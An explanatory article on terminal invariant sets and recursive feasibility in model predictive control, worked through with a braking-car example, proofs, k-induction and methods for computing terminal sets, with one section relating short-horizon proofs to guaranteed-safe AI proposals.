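# Terminal invariant sets and recursive feasibility: turning short-horizon safety proofs into indefinite ones

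## Why a safe short plan can still lead to disaster

Many automatic controllers use a mathematical model of the system they steer to find a sequence of actions that stays within stated limits for a short time ahead, then act on that plan. Recursive feasibility means that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Engineers usually ensure this by making every plan end in a terminal set, a collection of states in which the controller already has a way to remain. The idea comes from control engineering, but it is relevant to any safety proof that covers a limited period when safety is needed indefinitely. Some proposals for safe AI rely on such proofs.

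### Planning a few steps at a time

The standard form of such planning is model predictive control (MPC). It starts from the state, the list of quantities that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determines how the system will evolve. The controller chooses the inputs. Disturbances are influences it does not choose, and for now there are none. The dynamics are the rule that turns one state into the next. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, writes this rule as x⁺ = f(x, u), where x is the current state, u the input and x⁺ the state one step later. The constraints require x to lie in a set X and u to lie in a set U at every moment.

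The horizon N is the number of steps that a plan covers. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) describes the control loop. The controller measures the state, predicts where different input sequences would lead over the next N steps, and picks the sequence that minimizes a cost function, written by the designer, while satisfying the constraints. It applies only the first input and discards the rest of the plan, then measures the new state and plans again.

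Designers keep the horizon N short to save computing time. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) notes that a shorter horizon speeds up computation but worsens the solution, and that a short-horizon scheme does not guarantee recursive feasibility by itself. A very small example can show this failure.

### A car, a wall and three steps

A car is heading straight for a wall. Its state is (d, v), where d is the gap in metres and v is the speed in metres per step. In each step the gap shrinks by v and the controller changes the speed by u, which is −2, 0 or +2, so d⁺ = d − v and v⁺ = v + u. The car must not hit the wall (d ≥ 0) or reverse (v ≥ 0). Speeds are always even, because a car that can only slow down by 2 at a time can never stop from an odd speed.

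Suppose the car is 25 metres away at speed 10. Its best option is to brake fully at every step. The table compares the result with the same manoeuvre from 30 metres.

| Step | Speed | Gap, starting from 25 | Gap, starting from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| 1 | 8 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | | 0 |

A planner with a three-step horizon, starting at 25 metres, predicts that full braking will give gaps of 15, 7 and 1. None is negative, so the plan is permitted. The car brakes fully, reaching a gap of 15 and a speed of 8, and the planner runs again. Full braking now gives 7, 1 and −3, and no other inputs do better, so no permitted plan remains. The crash was already unavoidable at 25 metres, but it was four steps away, beyond the planner's horizon.

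That car could not have stopped in time from where it started, but a short-sighted planner can also get a car into trouble from a safe position. Suppose the car starts at 30 metres and speed 10, where it has just enough room to stop, and the cost function favours closing the gap quickly. Holding speed for one step and then braking gives gaps of 20, 10 and 2, all permitted. After the first step of this plan, the gap is 20 and the speed is still 10. Full braking from there gives 10, 2 and −4. The car can no longer stop in time, even though the plan it was following broke no constraint within its horizon.

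The lecture notes *Recursive feasibility* include a similar simulation, again with a planner that looks three steps ahead. The system has two state variables, each confined to the range from −1 to 1. With inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, the planner keeps finding solutions. When the inputs are narrowed to ±0.25, it finds a solution from the starting state (−1, 1), but the system then moves to roughly (−0.10, 0.75), where no solution exists. The notes also compute the region from which the constraints can hold forever, which covers about 65% of the permitted square. Where the first variable equals −1, this region extends only to 0.975 in the second, so the simulation started just outside it.

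### What a longer horizon does and does not fix

A four-step planner would have rejected the start at 25 metres. At speed 10, the smallest gap a planner accepts is 10 metres if it checks one step ahead, 18 metres for two steps, 24 for three, 28 for four and 30 for five or more.

Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009) show in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* that as the number of steps k grows, the set of states that pass a k-step check can only shrink or stay the same, and that it always contains every state from which the constraints can hold forever. An exact finite check therefore never rejects a state with a safe future, but it can accept a state without one. The three-step check does this for the car at speed 10 with any gap of at least 24 but less than 30 metres.

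Five steps are enough at speed 10 because the car stops within five steps. At speed 20 it needs ten steps and 110 metres to stop, but a five-step check would accept 80 metres of clear road. Fraichard (2007) makes the same point about robots in general in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*. If obstacles stand still, a horizon as long as the robot's stopping time can be safe. If they move, a collision may lie arbitrarily far in the future, so Fraichard concludes that the robot should reason over an infinite horizon, or at least until it reaches its goal, provided that the goal state is itself safe. This condition on the goal state already contains the idea of a terminal set. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), planning takes more computation as the horizon grows, and a finite horizon alone still does not certify safety for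 all future times.

A clean operating record is weak evidence that a robot's planning method is safe. Fraichard reviewed robotic museum guides and an automated wheelchair that had worked among crowds without noticeable collision problems, and found that each one's collision-avoidance method violated at least one of three basic safety criteria. The wheelchair's method accounted for moving obstacles but ignored collisions beyond a set time. Fraichard's explanation, offered as a provocative conjecture, was that the people nearby had avoided the machines.

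### The sets behind an indefinite guarantee

*The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) describes a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h only 2 metres from a large wall. Like the car at 25 metres, it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the collision. Roboticists call the set of all such states the region of inevitable collision, and for a simple point mass it grows with the square of the speed.

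Fraichard gives the stopping distance in continuous time as v²/2a, where a is the maximum deceleration. With v = 10 and a = 2, this is 25 metres. The stepwise car needs 30 because it travels through each step at the speed it had when the step began. A designer who used the continuous formula would therefore have approved the start from which the car hits the wall.

The right boundary is the stopping distance under full braking, v + (v − 2) + … + 2 = v(v + 2)/4, which is 30 for v = 10. No other sequence of inputs stops the car in a shorter distance, so it can avoid the wall forever exactly when d ≥ v(v + 2)/4.

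A set of permitted states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted input keeps the system in the set. In symbols, S ⊆ X is control-invariant if, for every x in S, there is a u in U with f(x, u) in S. The parked states, with v = 0 and d ≥ 0, form such a set, since leaving the speed unchanged keeps the car parked. The set of all permitted states is not control-invariant, because some states satisfy the constraints now but leave no way to keep satisfying them. For example, from a gap of 1 at speed 4, every input leads to a gap of −3.

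The viability kernel is the set of all states from which the system can avoid violation forever. *VBOC* (2023), a paper on robot arms, writes it in essentially this form:

K = {x(0) in X : there are inputs u(0), u(1), … in U such that x(i) is in X for every i ≥ 0}.

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) identifies K with the largest safe control-invariant set and describes it as the complement of the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. For the car at even speeds, K is the set where d ≥ v(v + 2)/4. This set is control-invariant because a parked car can stay parked, and a moving car in K that brakes is left with a gap of at least v(v + 2)/4 − v = v(v − 2)/4, which is the gap required at its new speed of v − 2.

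A terminal set T is a set in which every plan must end, so it adds the constraint that x(N) must lie in T. If T contains only parked states, the three-step planner has no valid plan from a speed above 6, because it cannot stop the car within three steps. It would reject a car at speed 10 even with a kilometre of clear road. If T is the whole kernel K, the planner accepts that car. It also accepts the start at 30 metres, but only with full braking, which ends at a gap of 6 and a speed of 4. It rejects the plan to hold speed first, since that plan ends at a gap of 2 and a speed of at least 6, where K requires a gap of 12 metres or more. It rejects every plan from the start at 25 metres.

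Fink notes that a larger terminal set is preferable because shrinking it also shrinks the set of states from which the controller can start. When the terminal set is the largest control-invariant set, the controller can start from exactly the states in that set, whatever the horizon. Even a one-step planner for the car would then accept every state from which the car can stay safe, and no others.

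Let F be the set of states from which at least one N-step plan meets all the constraints, including any terminal constraint. The controller is recursively feasible if, for every x in F, applying the first input u of its chosen plan leads to a state f(x, u) that is also in F. Without a terminal set, the three-step planner is not recursively feasible, because it moves from (25, 10), which is in F, to (15, 8), which is not. With a control-invariant terminal set, it is recursively feasible, because the unused part of each plan, extended by one more step inside the set, is a feasible plan from the next state.

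*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes recursive feasibility as a guarantee that a problem feasible at the first loop remains feasible forever, so someone still has to establish a feasible first plan. A terminal set stops the controller from driving a car that starts inside K into a state such as 25 metres and speed 10, but it cannot save a car that is already there.

Moving obstacles make the kernel much harder to use. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* applies viability theory to robots and finds that safety in dynamic environments cannot, in general, be ensured forever, though its method does so in two special cases. In the car example, the wall is stationary and the model of the car's dynamics is exact.

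### The same gap in guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, whereas current practice relies mainly on testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build it from three parts. A world model describes the system's environment mathematically, including how the system's outputs affect it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces either a proof of compliance or a bound on the probability of failure. In the car example, the world model is the two update equations, the specification is d ≥ 0 at every step, and the verifier is a program that checks plans.

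A correct proof that a plan is safe for a few steps does not rule out harm afterwards. For example, the car at 25 metres and speed 10 can provably avoid the wall for three steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple illustration of the same form, in which the specification covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved to comply within the model then complies in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound does not limit how bad the state may be after those n steps, even if the world model could describe what follows. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for autonomous operation over an infinite horizon, and for limited deployments that end in a safe mode, meaning shutdown or reduced operation. The second option requires that a safe mode still be reachable when the time runs out.

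Checking longer plans will not close this gap for AI agents. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while software-repair tasks can take more than 100 and autonomous research more than 500. The number of states to check grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The survey discusses verifying long plans in segments, which may let proofs cover much longer plans, but such a proof would still not cover what happens after the last step. For AI in physical machines, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a step can pose little immediate danger and still leave the machine with no safe way to continue. The car at 30 metres takes such a step when it holds its speed one time too many.

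A proof over N steps needs an added condition to hold at every later step. For the car, that condition is a single inequality on the last state of each plan, d ≥ v(v + 2)/4, and deriving it took one sum. The derivation was easy because the state has two numbers, the wall does not move and the model is exact. An AI system deployed among people has none of these advantages, and a proof about its next thirty actions does not provide the equivalent inequality.

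## Proving that each plan can be followed by another

A short theorem explains why the car's inequality extends a short check indefinitely. The theorem holds for any system with an exact model and a control-invariant terminal set. Its proof uses the current plan to build one acceptable plan for the next step, without predicting which plan the controller will choose.

### The theorem and its proof

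A plan of N inputs is feasible if every input lies in U, every predicted state lies in X, and the last state lies in the terminal set T. As before, F is the set of states from which a feasible plan exists.

Suppose that T lies inside X and is control-invariant, and that the model is exact. Then if the system starts in F and the controller applies the first input of any feasible plan at each step, the system stays in F forever.

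Let u(0), …, u(N−1) be a feasible plan from the current state x, and let x(0) = x, x(1), …, x(N) be the predicted states under that plan.

1. The controller applies u(0). Because the model is exact, the system moves to the predicted state x(1).
2. Drop u(0) from the plan. The remaining inputs u(1), …, u(N−1) lead from x(1) to x(N), but there are only N−1 of them, one too few for a full plan.
3. The state x(N) lies in T, and T is control-invariant, so some input w in U gives a next state f(x(N), w) that is also in T. Append w to the plan.
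4. Check the inputs. The old plan was feasible, so u(1), …, u(N−1) lie in U, and so does w.
5. Check the states. The old plan was feasible, so x(1), …, x(N−1) lie in X. The state x(N) lies in T and therefore in X.
6. Check the end. The new last state, f(x(N), w), lies in T.

The new sequence is therefore a feasible plan from x(1), so x(1) is in F. The same argument applies from x(1) and, by induction, at every later step. Every state in F satisfies the constraints, so the system never violates them.

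Rawlings uses this shifted plan as a candidate for the next step, and the controller can replace it with a better one. Finding one feasible plan at the start shows that the system is in F, so nobody has to compute all of F, which is usually impractical for complicated systems.

The plans do not have to be optimal either. Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, point out that a solver may stop at a poor solution because it runs out of time or gets stuck in a local optimum. This reduces performance, but the guarantee still holds as long as the solver finds some feasible plan at the start and begins each later search from the shifted plan.

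Chen and Allgöwer's version of the theorem is for systems that change continuously, and it needs one more assumption. Their rule for staying in the terminal set adjusts the input continuously, but a digital controller normally holds each input constant until the next measurement. They therefore assume that measurements come often enough for the state to remain in the set between them.

### The proof applied to the car

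Let T be the set of parked states, with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. A planner with a five-step horizon, starting at speed 10 with a gap of 30 metres, has only one feasible plan, which is to brake fully at every step. The table shows that plan and the one the proof builds from it.

| Plan | Inputs | Predicted gaps | Predicted speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from gap 30 and speed 10 | −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 20, 12, 6, 2, 0 | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 |
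| Shifted, from gap 20 and speed 8 | −2, −2, −2, −2, 0 | 12, 6, 2, 0, 0 | 6, 4, 2, 0, 0 |

The appended input is 0, which leaves a parked car parked.

A car at speed v needs v/2 steps to stop, so a planner with horizon N accepts the states with v ≤ 2N and d ≥ v(v + 2)/4. At speed 10, the planner therefore needs a horizon of at least 5. With a horizon of 3, it can certify only speeds up to 6.

The kind of mistake a short-horizon planner makes depends on its terminal set. This table gives the smallest gap, in metres, that each planner accepts at speed 10.

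| Horizon | No terminal set | Parked states | Whole kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | rejects every gap | 30 |
| 2 | 18 | rejects every gap | 30 |
| 3 | 24 | rejects every gap | 30 |
| 4 | 28 | rejects every gap | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With a short horizon and no terminal set, the planner accepts too many cars. If the parked states are the terminal set, it rejects cars that could have stopped, but accepts them when the horizon is lengthened. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, prove more generally that if the terminal set T is control-invariant, every state that a planner accepts with horizon N−1 is also acceptable with horizon N, because the system can spend the extra step inside T.

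The set of feasible starting states can grow rapidly as the horizon lengthens. Rawlings gives an example with two state variables, where an input u adds u to the first and u³ to the second, and every plan must end with both at zero. With a one-step horizon, the feasible starting states form a single curve. With two steps they fill a region of the plane, and with three steps every state is feasible.

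With the whole kernel K as terminal set, a one-step planner only checks whether its single input leads to a state with d ≥ v(v + 2)/4. At speed 10, it allows full braking from 30 metres or more. It allows holding speed from 40 metres, since the car will then have 30 left at the same speed, and accelerating from 52 metres, since the car will then have the 42 it needs at speed 12. A horizon of 1 is enough because the inequality accounts for the whole braking manoeuvre.

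A terminal set that merely looks safe does not guarantee that each plan can be followed by another. Suppose the designer requires every three-step plan to end with the car short of the wall and at a speed of 4 or less. From 25 metres at speed 10, full braking ends at a gap of 1 and a speed of 4, so the plan passes. The proof fails at step 3 because every input from that final state takes the car into the wall. The car therefore crashes, as it did without a terminal constraint.

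A small terminal set, even a valid one, also restricts how the system can move. With the parked states as T and a horizon of 5, a car that starts at speed 10 must brake immediately and can never again go faster than 8, however long the road, because accelerating from 8 to 10 and then stopping would take six steps. Rawlings states the general rule that after one step, the system is in the set of states that a planner with horizon N−1 would accept, and it never leaves that set.

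### Staying safe and reaching a target

The theorem does not guarantee that the system reaches its goal. Suppose a car is parked 30 metres from the wall, and its owner wants it right up against the wall. If the cost function penalizes only accelerating and braking, the optimal plan is to stay parked, so the car never reaches the wall even though the controller is recursively feasible.

Grüne's *Nominal Model Predictive Control* treats recursive feasibility and stability as separate properties. Stability here means that the system converges to a target state and stays close to it if it starts close. A control-invariant terminal set ensures recursive feasibility, but stability also requires a condition on the costs.

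The stage cost ℓ(x, u) is the charge for one step. It is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. The terminal cost W(x) is a charge on the last state of the plan, which stands in for the cost of everything after the horizon. Let V(x) be the smallest total, stage costs plus terminal cost, of any feasible plan from x. The further condition is that from every x in T, some permitted input u keeps the system in T and satisfies

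W(f(x, u)) ≤ W(x) − ℓ(x, u).

At every state in T, some action lowers the terminal cost by at least that action's stage cost.

The shifted plan now does a second job. Compared with the old plan, it no longer pays for the first step, ℓ(x, u(0)). It pays for one new step at the end, ℓ(x(N), w), and its terminal cost changes from W(x(N)) to W(f(x(N), w)). By the condition, the two changes at the end add up to zero or less. The shifted plan therefore costs at most V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)), and the best plan from the new state costs no more than that:

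V(x(1)) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)).

A Lyapunov function is a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step until the system reaches the target. The stored energy of a machine with friction behaves this way as the machine comes to rest. V is a Lyapunov function for the controlled system. It cannot fall below zero, and until the system reaches the target, each step lowers it by an amount that depends on the remaining distance, so the system must converge. A full proof also needs an upper bound on V in terms of that distance, which Rawlings describes as the most involved part.

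In one of Rawlings's examples, the state is a single number with x⁺ = x + u, the input lies between −1 and 1, the target is 0 and the stage cost is (x² + u²)/2. Let T be the interval from −1 to 1 and let the terminal cost be x². From any x in T, the input −x reaches the target in one step. The stage cost of that step is x², and the terminal cost falls by the same amount, so the condition holds.

With a horizon of 2 and starting from x = 3, the only feasible plan is to apply −1 twice, passing through 2 and ending at 1. Its total cost is 8.5, made up of 5 for the first step, 2.5 for the second and 1 at the end. After the first step, the shifted plan from x = 2 has a cost of 3.5, which is 8.5 minus the first step's 5. The best plan from x = 2 has a cost of about 3.33, so V falls by slightly more than the 5 required by the proof.

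The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Rawlings and colleagues run the same system with a terminal cost of x²/2 and no terminal set. The inequality then fails at every state except the target, but the controller still converges. To show only that the system never breaks a limit, one can leave out the terminal cost, because none of the six steps of the feasibility proof uses it.

### From a terminal point to a terminal set

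Early versions of the method made every plan end exactly at the target. In *Optimal Infinite-Horizon Feedback Laws for a General Class of Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, Keerthi and Gilbert (1988) proved stability for such a controller using its accumulated cost as a Lyapunov function. A single point is a valid terminal set if some permitted input holds the system there.

Keerthi and Gilbert also let the horizon vary from step to step, as long as it never shrinks by more than one step at a time. After the first step of a plan is carried out, the rest is one step shorter than the original, and the next horizon must be long enough to fit it. For example, a five-step planner can safely slow the car from speed 10 to speed 8, but if a shortage of computing power then cut the horizon to three steps, the planner could no longer find a plan that stops the car.

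In one simulation, a limited force had to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. A planner with a 30-step horizon brought the state to within 0.01 of the target in 26 steps. The common shortcut, a linear control rule with its output capped at the force limit, took 72 steps from the same start.

Chen and Allgöwer note that for nonlinear systems, a numerical solver would need infinitely many iterations to hit a point exactly, and that an approximate hit loses the stability guarantee close to the target. Michalska and Mayne (1993), in *Robust receding horizon control of constrained nonlinear systems*, replaced the point with a region around the target. Their planner steers the system into the region, where a simple linear controller takes over. Chen and Allgöwer removed this switch. They use the linear controller only in advance, to calculate the region and the terminal cost, and the planner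 then runs both inside and outside the region.

Chen and Allgöwer compared three controllers on an unstable system with two state variables, from six starting states.

| Requirement on the end of each plan | Planning horizon (time units) | Computing time per run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| End in a region, with a terminal cost | 1.5 | 570 to 859 |
| No requirement and no terminal cost | 3.5 | 1,492 to 1,724 |
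| End exactly at the target | 3.5 | 5,093 and 5,729, with no feasible plan from the other four starts |

The controller with no requirement was unstable at a horizon of 1.5, and its designers found the horizon of 3.5 by trial and error. The computing times come from one small system on 1990s computers, so they mean little now. The four failed starts are more instructive, since they show a drawback of shrinking the terminal set to a point.

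*Constrained model predictive control* (Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) brought these results together. Grüne describes the survey as probably the first systematic development of the conditions the stability proof needs, and as the source of the now standard framework.

### The same induction in program verification

People who verify software have long faced the same problem, because a program may run indefinitely but a check covers a limited number of steps. Bounded model checking examines every possible run up to a fixed length. *Boosting k Induction with Continuously Refined Invariants* (2015) states that, for systems that can run without limit, this method can find violations but cannot prove that there are none.

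The usual remedy is induction. As the ZJU Automated Reasoning Group teaches it, the verifier shows that a property holds in the initial states and that whenever it holds in one state, it also holds in the next. A property that passes both tests is an inductive invariant, and it holds at every step of every run.

A property can be true at every step of a program and still fail the second test, because the test also covers states the program never reaches. If a program starts the car at 30 metres and speed 10 and brakes until it stops, the gap never becomes negative. But d ≥ 0 is not an inductive invariant, because one such unreached state, a gap of 1 and a speed of 4, satisfies it and the car then hits the wall. The stronger property d ≥ v(v + 2)/4 passes both tests and implies d ≥ 0. The verifier therefore needs the same inequality as the controller's designer.

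With k-induction, a longer check can sometimes take the place of a stronger property. Gurfinkel and Ivrii's definition requires the property to hold in every state the system can reach in up to k steps, and to hold at the next step whenever it has held for k steps in a row.

If the car's speed can never exceed 10, k = 6 is enough to prove d ≥ 0. The first six gaps are 30, 20, 12, 6, 2 and 0, and any car that has braked through six states without hitting the wall has stopped. Five states are too few, because a car at 29 metres and speed 10 has gaps of 29, 19, 11, 5 and 1 before it crashes. With no upper limit on speed, no value of k works, because a fast enough car can pass any fixed number of checks and then hit the wall. The verifier must then look for a stronger property again.

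Control invariance requires only that some permitted input keep the system in the set, whereas inductive invariance requires that every step the program can take from the set stay in it. This difference disappears once the designer has fixed the controller, because the car and its planner together then behave like a program, and F is an inductive invariant of it. The existence of a first feasible plan is the base case, and the shifted plan supplies the inductive step.

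### The six conditions

An indefinite guarantee by terminal set requires six things, and the proof fails if any of them is missing.

1. **A fixed, measurable state.** The same list of quantities must describe the system at every step, and the controller must know their values. Rawlings and colleagues assume a known state and treat errors in estimating it as a matter for robust methods. If a car at gap 20 and speed 10 has a sensor that reads 8, the planner will accept a state from which the car cannot stop.
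2. **Constraints defined on that state.** The planner can only rule out harms that the state and inputs describe. If the car's state does not include the position of a pedestrian, no check on d and v will protect one.
3. **Dynamics with every disturbance inside a stated bound.** The proof above sets the bound at zero when it places the system exactly at x(1). One step of brake failure at 30 metres and speed 10 leaves the car at 20 metres and the same speed, where it needs 30. Robust versions of the theorem allow for larger bounds, at the price of a more demanding terminal set.
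4. **A non-empty terminal set within the constraints.** Some systems do not have one. If the car could never go slower than 2, it would reach the wall from any distance, and no state would be safe forever.
5. **A known action that keeps the system there.** The theorem needs only the existence of such an action. A controller that knows it can also write down the next feasible plan without searching.
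6. **A first plan that reaches the set within the horizon, and every later decision made in time.** The car at 25 metres and speed 10 has no such plan, and the car at 30 metres loses its only one if it holds its speed for a step while the planner is still computing. A controller that has stored the shifted plan can apply its next input whenever the solver is late.

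## Finding a terminal set, or a horizon long enough to do without one

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the designer has a terminal set. For the car, a short formula gave the largest possible one. Few systems have such a formula, so designers usually compute a smaller set, approximate the largest one, or plan far enough ahead to do without one. These options differ in how much work they take and in how many starting states the controller can accept.

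A system with one state variable shows most of the differences. Let x⁺ = 2x + u, with the input u between −1 and 1 and the state x between −10 and 10. From x = 1, the input −1 keeps the state at 1. From x = 1.5, applying −1 at every step gives 2, 3, 5, 9 and then 17, which violates the state constraint. With no disturbances, the viability kernel is therefore the interval from −1 to 1, a tenth of the permitted range.

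### A single equilibrium

The easiest terminal set to find is a single equilibrium, a state where a known input holds the system still. Here that is x = 0 with u = 0, which requires no computation.

However, a short horizon rules out many safe starts, as with the parked states in the car example. A one-step planner accepts only states between −0.5 and 0.5, because the input can cancel a doubled state of at most 1. The limit rises to 0.75 with two steps, 0.875 with three and 0.999 with ten, so a ten-step horizon excludes very few safe starts for the scalar system. A system that takes thousands of steps to come to rest would need a horizon of that length.

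### An ellipsoid around the equilibrium

The designer can replace the point with a region around it. Suppose the linear rule u = −kx controls the scalar system. The state then follows x⁺ = (2 − k)x, which shrinks towards zero if k is between 1 and 3, and the input stays within its limits as long as |x| ≤ 1/k. With k = 2, the state reaches zero in one step and the region extends to ±0.5. With k = 1.25, the region extends to ±0.8, but each step removes only a quarter of the remaining distance.

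For linear systems, *CS159 Lecture 4 Supplementary Material* (Rosolia, 2021) uses the linear quadratic regulator's rule, which minimizes the total objective when there are no constraints. The terminal set is the largest set of states that the system never leaves under this rule and in which the rule satisfies every constraint. If the objective for the scalar system adds x² + u² at each step, k is about 1.62 and the set extends to about ±0.62.

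Chen and Allgöwer give a procedure for nonlinear systems in continuous time, with limits on the inputs.

1. Approximate the dynamics near the equilibrium by a linear system with matrices A and B, and find a linear rule u = Kx that stabilizes it. Write A_K for A + BK, the matrix of the controlled linear system.
2. Choose a number κ, at least zero and smaller than the rate at which the slowest part of the controlled linear system decays. Solve (A_K + κI)ᵀP + P(A_K + κI) = −(Q + KᵀRK) for the matrix P, where Q and R are the weights on state and input in the cost. The quantity xᵀPx becomes the terminal cost, and the states with xᵀPx ≤ α form an ellipsoid.
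3. Find the largest α for which Kx respects the input limits everywhere in the ellipsoid.
4. Shrink α until the error of the linear approximation is too small to push the state outwards. It is small enough if its size, divided by the size of the state, never exceeds κ times the ratio of P's smallest eigenvalue to its largest.

Inside the terminal ellipsoid, xᵀPx keeps decreasing under the control law u = Kx, so the state moves into smaller and smaller ellipsoids and never leaves the terminal one.

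The last step can make the region much smaller. In Chen and Allgöwer's example, an unstable system with two state variables, the input limits allowed α = 12.5, but the error test reduced it to 0.025. The area of the ellipse is proportional to α, so the test removed 99.8% of the region. Searching numerically for the worst point in the ellipse, instead of using the general bound, raised α to 0.7. This made the region 28 times as large, but still less than 6% of what the input limits allowed. The region generally shrinks as the system becomes more nonlinear. If no linear rule can stabilize the system, the region shrinks to just the equilibrium.

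### The largest set, by working backwards

To find the whole kernel, a designer can compute backwards. Let Pre(S) be the set of states from which some permitted input leads into S. A set C of permitted states is control-invariant exactly when C lies inside Pre(C). Rosolia's algorithm starts with all the permitted states and repeatedly removes those that have no way to stay:

Ω₀ = X, and Ωₖ₊₁ = Pre(Ωₖ) ∩ Ωₖ.

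The algorithm stops when a round removes no states, and the remaining set is the largest control-invariant set. Before that, Ωₖ, the set left after k rounds, contains exactly the states that pass a k-step check.

In the scalar system, if Ωₖ is the interval from −b to b, a state x is kept in the next round when 2|x| − 1 ≤ b, so the new bound is (b + 1)/2. Starting from 10, the bounds are 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and so on, and after k rounds the bound is 1 + 9/2ᵏ. This approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the algorithm never stops.

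None of these intervals is control-invariant, because from the edge of an interval with b > 1, even the best input moves the state to 2b − 1, which is greater than b. A designer who stopped after three rounds and used ±2.125 as the terminal set would allow plans that end at 2.125, where the next state must be at least 3.25.

Working outwards from an equilibrium avoids this problem. The iteration starts with S₀ = {0}, and Sₖ₊₁ is the set of permitted states from which some input leads into Sₖ. The limit after k rounds is now 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Each of these intervals is control-invariant, because every state in Sₖ₊₁ can move into Sₖ, which lies inside Sₖ₊₁. The same reasoning works for any system if the starting set is control-invariant. The designer can therefore stop after any round, and stopping early only makes the set smaller.

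The table compares the terminal sets by the largest |x| that a planner for the scalar system accepts.

| Terminal set | Horizon 1 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 2.125 | 1.0088 |
| The point 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.9990 |
| ±0.62, from the linear rule | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.9996 |
| The whole kernel, ±1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the planner with no terminal set accepts states that it cannot save.

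For some systems, the calculation from outside does finish. *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, by Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann, gives an example with two state variables in which the sets stop shrinking after three rounds, so a three-step check identifies the kernel exactly. If the car's speed can never exceed 10, its sets stop shrinking after five rounds.

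### More variables and nonlinear dynamics

The most direct way to run the backward calculation on a computer is to divide each state variable into small intervals and test every combination. With 100 intervals per variable, the scalar system has 100 combinations and the car has 10,000. A robot arm with three joints has six state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so it has a trillion combinations.

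Linear systems with flat-sided constraint sets do not need a grid. In each round, one can write the set as a list of linear inequalities in x and u, then eliminate u to leave inequalities in x alone. Eliminating u is laborious and can make the list much longer. Rosolia concludes that terminal sets and costs are hard to compute even for linear systems without disturbances. Explicit MPC, which calculates the controller's whole response in advance so that it only has to look up its next input, has a similar problem. Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025) write in *Safe-by-Design* that the work it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

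Nonlinear dynamics can also complicate the kernel's shape. For a stabilizable linear system with a bounded convex constraint set that contains the target in its interior, Boccia and colleagues show that the kernel is convex, so it has no dents or holes. Nonlinear dynamics can bend a flat-sided set or split it into pieces. Under x⁺ = x², for instance, the states that lead into the interval from 1 to 2 form two separate intervals, one on each side of zero. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues conclude in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) that computing the kernel exactly is not feasible for nonlinear systems in general. Designers then either look for a smaller set with a simple formula or train a neural network to approximate the largest one.

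### Barrier functions built from polynomials

A control barrier function describes a set by a formula. In Olucak and colleagues' version, the set contains the states with h(x) ≤ 0, and at each of them some permitted input must satisfy

dh/dt ≤ −a·h(x),

where a is a positive constant. Well inside the set, h is negative and may rise. The permitted rate of increase falls to zero at the boundary, so the state cannot cross it.

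Olucak and colleagues use polynomials to find such a function. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can never be negative, as with x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. A computer can search for coefficients that make this decomposition possible, which proves an inequality at every state without checking a grid of points. They search for a barrier function h, a terminal cost V and a feedback rule together. Throughout the set, the constraints must hold, the rule must use only permitted inputs, h must satisfy the barrier condition, and V must fall at least as fast as the stage cost accumulates. The method requires polynomial dynamics, and the designer has to choose the degrees of the polynomials, which affect the size of the resulting set.

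Once the set is ready, the controller chooses at each moment the input that minimizes the stage cost plus the rate of change of V, subject to the barrier condition. This is MPC with the horizon shrunk to an instant, and it resembles the one-step car planner that uses the whole kernel. Olucak and colleagues prove that the problem has a solution at every state in the set, that the system never leaves the set, and that it converges to the target.

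In tests, the controller had to turn a simulated satellite with the Hubble Space Telescope's inertia by 75, 90 and 110 degrees. Each controller had to make a decision every 100 milliseconds.

| Controller | Preparation (s) | Mean time per decision (ms) | Worst time (ms) | Mean time to settle (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function, instant horizon | 72.3 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 2,276 |
| One-step MPC with the same set and cost | 72.3 | 3.8 | 11.8 | 2,277 |
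| MPC with one solver iteration per decision | 16.4 | 51.2 | 585.6 | 2,587 |
| MPC with a full solver | 16.4 | 1,009.4 | 11,842 | 2,587 |

The full planner was about ten times too slow on average. It needed a horizon of 200 to 400 seconds to reach its ellipsoidal terminal set, so using a larger set calculated in advance avoided most of the computation.

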